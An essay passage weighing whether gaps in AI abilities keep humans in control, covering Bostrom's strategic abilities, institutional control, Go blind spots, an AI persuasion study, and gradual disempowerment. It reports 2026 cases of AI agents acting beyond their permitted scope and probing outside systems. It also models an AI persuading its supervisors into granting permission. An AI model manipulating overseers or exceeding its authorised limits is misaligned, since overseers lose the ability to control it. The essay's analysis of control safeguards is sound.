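Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, claims that AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous and that superiority in "a few strategic domains" is enough. He doesn't name the domains or argue for the claim. Bostrom had listed six strategically important abilities in *Superintelligence*:

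| Ability | What a system could gain from it |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | The other five abilities |
| Strategy | Success in long plans against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Help from people, including those who guard it |
| Hacking | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technological research | Weapons and means of surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Wealth, which buys influence and resources |

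None of these obviously requires a body, a sense of humour or consciousness. But Bostrom wasn't sure a system could have some of them and lack the others for long. He suspected building a machine with any one of them would require solving the problem of AI as a whole. If he is right, a narrow system is unlikely to take control by itself.

AI's poor long-term memory matters most in strategy. A defender of step 6 could reasonably say that this weakness currently helps people keep control. However, developers are working hard to fix it, because customers want systems that remember.

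A person can also supply what the system lacks. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, calls a program a "savant" if it greatly exceeds people in only one or a few areas. He argues that a malicious person with a savant is a nearer threat than a superintelligence, and that the danger depends mostly on the equipment or organisation that the two can use. A superintelligence with no way to communicate or move anything would be harmless. Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security services carried out his orders and killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos writes that Stalin could not have done this in Switzerland.

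Sotos calculates how much one more dangerous actor would matter. If $N$ independent actors could each destroy civilisation, and each has a probability $P$ of doing so in any year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting

$$T = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1-P)}$$

years. With 3,000 such people and a probability of one in a million each, $T$ is 231 years. Adding one superintelligence with the same probability shortens this by only 28 days.

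The result depends on giving the machine the same low probability as a person. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of destroying civilisation each year, which is equivalent to adding about 50,000 dangerous people. He argues that a world with that many dangerous people is more likely than such a machine, and would come sooner. But if the machine did arrive in a world with only 3,000 dangerous people, $T$ would fall from 231 years to about 13.

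His argument is about harm, which isn't the same as loss of control. He points out that snakes, with their tiny brains, kill about 100,000 people a year, but nobody thinks they control humans. Conversely, a dictator could keep perfect control of an AI system and use it to kill people. Even if step 6 is true, AI could still be unsafe.

### Control through institutions

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can stay in control of AI without being better than it at any particular task. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained technologies that people use. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" (quoted on the blog ayjay).

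Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better tools. AI is another such tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that comparing AI with an unaided person is misleading, because the people facing a powerful AI system would have AI systems too.

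They also expect power to pass to AI slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Organisations normally try a new system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a program that took instructions absurdly literally would fail early, when it could do little damage.

People can control an AI system in many ways without being more intelligent than it is. They can limit its permissions, monitor it, audit it, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision, much as factory workers moved from doing things by hand to running machines. They think companies will have good reason to keep control, since unreliable systems are bad for business, and that regulation can make up for weak incentives.

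Narayanan and Kapoor therefore agree with the conclusion of step 6 but reject the premise it needs. Shareholders can control a company without being able to do its engineers' work, because the law lets them appoint its directors. If control over AI works the same way, humans could keep it even if AI gained the skills it now lacks.

The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that slow effects don't make a technology normal, because the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. Unlike an electric motor, for example, AI can check the work of AI, and companies already use it this way.

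I think the most serious problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's case is the idea that a system earns trust on small tasks. This works if the system behaves the same way when more is at stake. But employees sometimes behave well for years and then embezzle money once they can sign cheques, and a system that could recognise tests might also pass them without being safe to trust. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can study and reduce. That may be right, but then control depends on how well the engineering goes as well as on institutions.

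In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes how a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new AI, could provide superhuman abilities without a single superhuman mind. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might design a bridge, another check the design, and a third estimate the cost. Together they could do the work of an engineering firm, but none would pursue an open-ended goal.

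Drexler argues that gaps in an AI's abilities help people keep control because people put them there. An AI that designs bridges doesn't need access to the firm's bank account or any idea of what the firm will build next year. This is the best argument I know that missing abilities protect us, but it gives no reason to expect machines to stay limited by nature, and the protection lasts only as long as people choose limited systems.

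Instead, developers now train one general model and use it for thousands of tasks, so a service that designs bridges may run on the same model as one that writes code. People can still limit the time, tools and information that each service gets, but the model has abilities that the task doesn't require. Many customers also want open-ended agents. A person who wants to make money may prefer a system that looks for any profitable opportunity over one that only does the accounts.

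### A blind spot in Go

The best evidence that people can exploit a superhuman system's weakness comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which first appeared in 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

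The attacking program relied on a trick and didn't play Go well in general. In the trick, KataGo's stones form a large ring around a group of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually fails to detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, although a good human player would see the threat.

People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during the games. The program was much stronger than AlphaGo, which had beaten one of the world's best players seven years earlier.

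KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a 2024 paper by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defences: extra training on such positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different neural network design. Some defences worked against the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the same ring trick. A known weakness in a superhuman system can therefore be very hard to remove.

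This supports the claim that AI's gaps can help people win a contest with it. But the researchers found the gap by running another AI system against KataGo over an enormous number of games. Human players hadn't found it in several years of playing against such programs. The researchers' success also depended on people already having control of KataGo, because they could practise on copies of it as often as they liked, and it couldn't refuse to play or change its own training.

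A blind spot is also an unreliable means of control. Nobody knows beforehand whether a new system will have a useful one, and criminals can exploit it as easily as the system's owner can. The owner of an AI system that guards a bank would want to remove its blind spots, even though they might help people stop the system if they ever needed to.

### AI against expert persuaders

In 2018, Mueller and Massaron rated machines "low to moderate" in interpersonal ability, which includes persuasion. Persuasion is also on Bostrom's list, because a system that can persuade people may not need to overcome them in any other way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people in 18,978 online conversations.

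In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The results below are in points on that scale, and the middle column shows how much more people's views moved than after a chat about a neutral topic.

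| Human persuaders | Effect on people's views | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Many later returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The sessions didn't significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

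The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

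This matters for step 6 because the AI didn't have to understand people better than the debaters did. It could make up for any lack of social skill by responding quickly and drawing on many facts. A person who relies on an ability that AI lacks can still lose to a system that gets the same result in another way.

The effects faded, however. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to donate much more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. All the conversations were written and between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that friends, doctors or experienced negotiators might do better than the human persuaders they tested.

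Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments make this prediction look less certain, but they don't refute it, because agreeing with a policy or giving a few pence to charity isn't necessarily against anyone's interests.

A small, temporary effect on a voter may not matter much, but a system that wants a supervisor's permission may only need to persuade her for a few minutes. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is about 63%. If two supervisors must agree and the system has to persuade each of them independently, the chance falls to about 1%:

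$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63 \qquad\qquad 1-(1-0.01^2)^{100} \approx 0.01$$

The second figure is too optimistic if a message that persuades one supervisor tends to persuade the other. Still, a simple rule can protect people who would individually lose the argument. Limiting how fast and how much a system may write to its supervisors can also protect them, since the AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write at their pace.

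### Who can order a pause

AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their permitted scope in 2026 and intruded on other organisations' systems, as both companies acknowledged. In late September OpenAI paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). The company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

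OpenAI's managers didn't need to be better than the models at mathematics or programming to make these decisions. The company has legal rights over the models and the computers they run on, and its employees follow its instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of control, and it is good evidence against the premise that control depends on superior skill.

It is weaker evidence that people will stay in control, because the pause came after agents had already crossed their limits, and a company can't stop something it hasn't noticed. Detecting a problem takes skill, so authority and ability are not completely separate. If a system's actions became too numerous or complicated for people to follow, its owner might still have the right to stop it but not know when to do so.

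OpenAI also made these decisions itself. Most people have no direct way to order such a pause, so "humans are in control" may mean that a few managers are in control. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it relies on the companies' cooperation, according to MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August, but a company that pauses loses time to its competitors.

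### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence governments and economies by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions depend on their work. A government needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders.

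If AI does this work instead, the second kind of influence disappears and the first gets weaker. Workers have little to gain from a strike if their employer can replace them at once. Kulveit and colleagues point out that wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. People who no longer earn wages would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

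Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded mainly by oil revenue. Such a government doesn't depend much on taxing its citizens, so it can often ignore them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might do the same.

Nobody has to intend this result. Companies replace their staff and governments automate their armies because their rivals have done so. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people might then live comfortably but have little say over the future, or they might become unable to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

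People could use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for a government that taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would depend less on them. The companies would also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

People don't always lose their rights when others stop needing their work, though. Pensioners in many countries have considerable political influence because they vote and own property. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. These cases are encouraging, but in both the state still needs many people's work, so they don't show what would happen if it needed almost nobody's.

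*Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. The process might interrupt itself, for example if mass unemployment led voters to restrict AI while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring how many important decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of some of them, and taxing income from AI to support human participation. They expect countries and companies to evade such rules if following them is expensive, so they consider international coordination essential.

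The abilities that AI lacks matter more here than in any contest over an off switch. In the earlier example of a ten-step job, the people who do the one step the machine does badly can ruin the whole job by refusing to work. People have bargaining power as long as the economy and the state contain many such steps. This is the most convincing version of step 6 I can think of, and it doesn't require people to be more intelligent than machines overall.

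That bargaining power is unevenly distributed, however. If a few thousand specialists can do all the remaining steps, no one else's work is needed, and an employer or a government may find it easy to satisfy the specialists alone. The bargaining power may also vanish quickly. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over most tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Wages then collapse before the last tasks are automated, so people in such an economy might feel most secure shortly before they lose their influence.
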